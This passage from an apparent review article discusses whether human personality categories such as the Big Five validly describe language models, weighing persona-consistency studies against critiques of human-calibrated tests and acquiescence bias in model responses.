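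The main argument for using human categories is that language models learned from human writing and can reproduce the traits it describes. Contreras cites Serapio-García and colleagues, who found correlations of about 0.80 to 0.90 between the largest instruction-tuned models' trait scores and established human benchmarks. Prompts that assigned a personality also changed the models' later writing as expected. *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations* (2026) applied Campbell and Fiske's approach to models playing assigned personas. Different methods of measuring the same trait had an average correlation of 0.69 in one dataset and 0.61 in the other, and 75 and 63 per cent of tests, respectively, met all three of the paper's criteria. Creative imagination and intellectual curiosity were the hardest to distinguish from other traits.

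Critics reply that a model's score can be consistent without meaning what it would mean for a person. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) argues that psychologists calibrate their tests on human populations, so the same score from a model may not reflect the same trait. The Big Five came from studying the words people use to describe one another, and *Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models* (2025) cautions that the same dimensions may not organise a model's behaviour. It cites work that found five to seven factors in models' outputs, which only partly overlap with the human ones.

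Models also tend to agree with statements regardless of their content. Because of this, the extraversion scale in Contreras's data had a reliability of only 0.17 until Contreras dropped the reverse-worded statements.

Better questions may solve only part of the problem. *The Artificial Personality Model* (2026) distinguishes whether a questionnaire's items suit machine behaviour from whether the Big Five organise that behaviour. It describes a comparison in which more heavily adapted questionnaires suited language models better, but notes that even high content validity did not produce the expected five factors. Human categories also do not fully explain the gap between self-report and behaviour, since Contreras found such a gap using categories designed for language models.

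The two sides are partly talking about different populations. The Big Five describe how people differ. Hsu and colleagues asked models to imitate individual people, and the larger instruction-tuned models had directions that partly matched the human pattern. Contreras compared 25 models with one another and found different factors. "Agreeableness" could therefore be a good name for a direction that distinguishes the characters a model can portray, even if it poorly describes how models differ.
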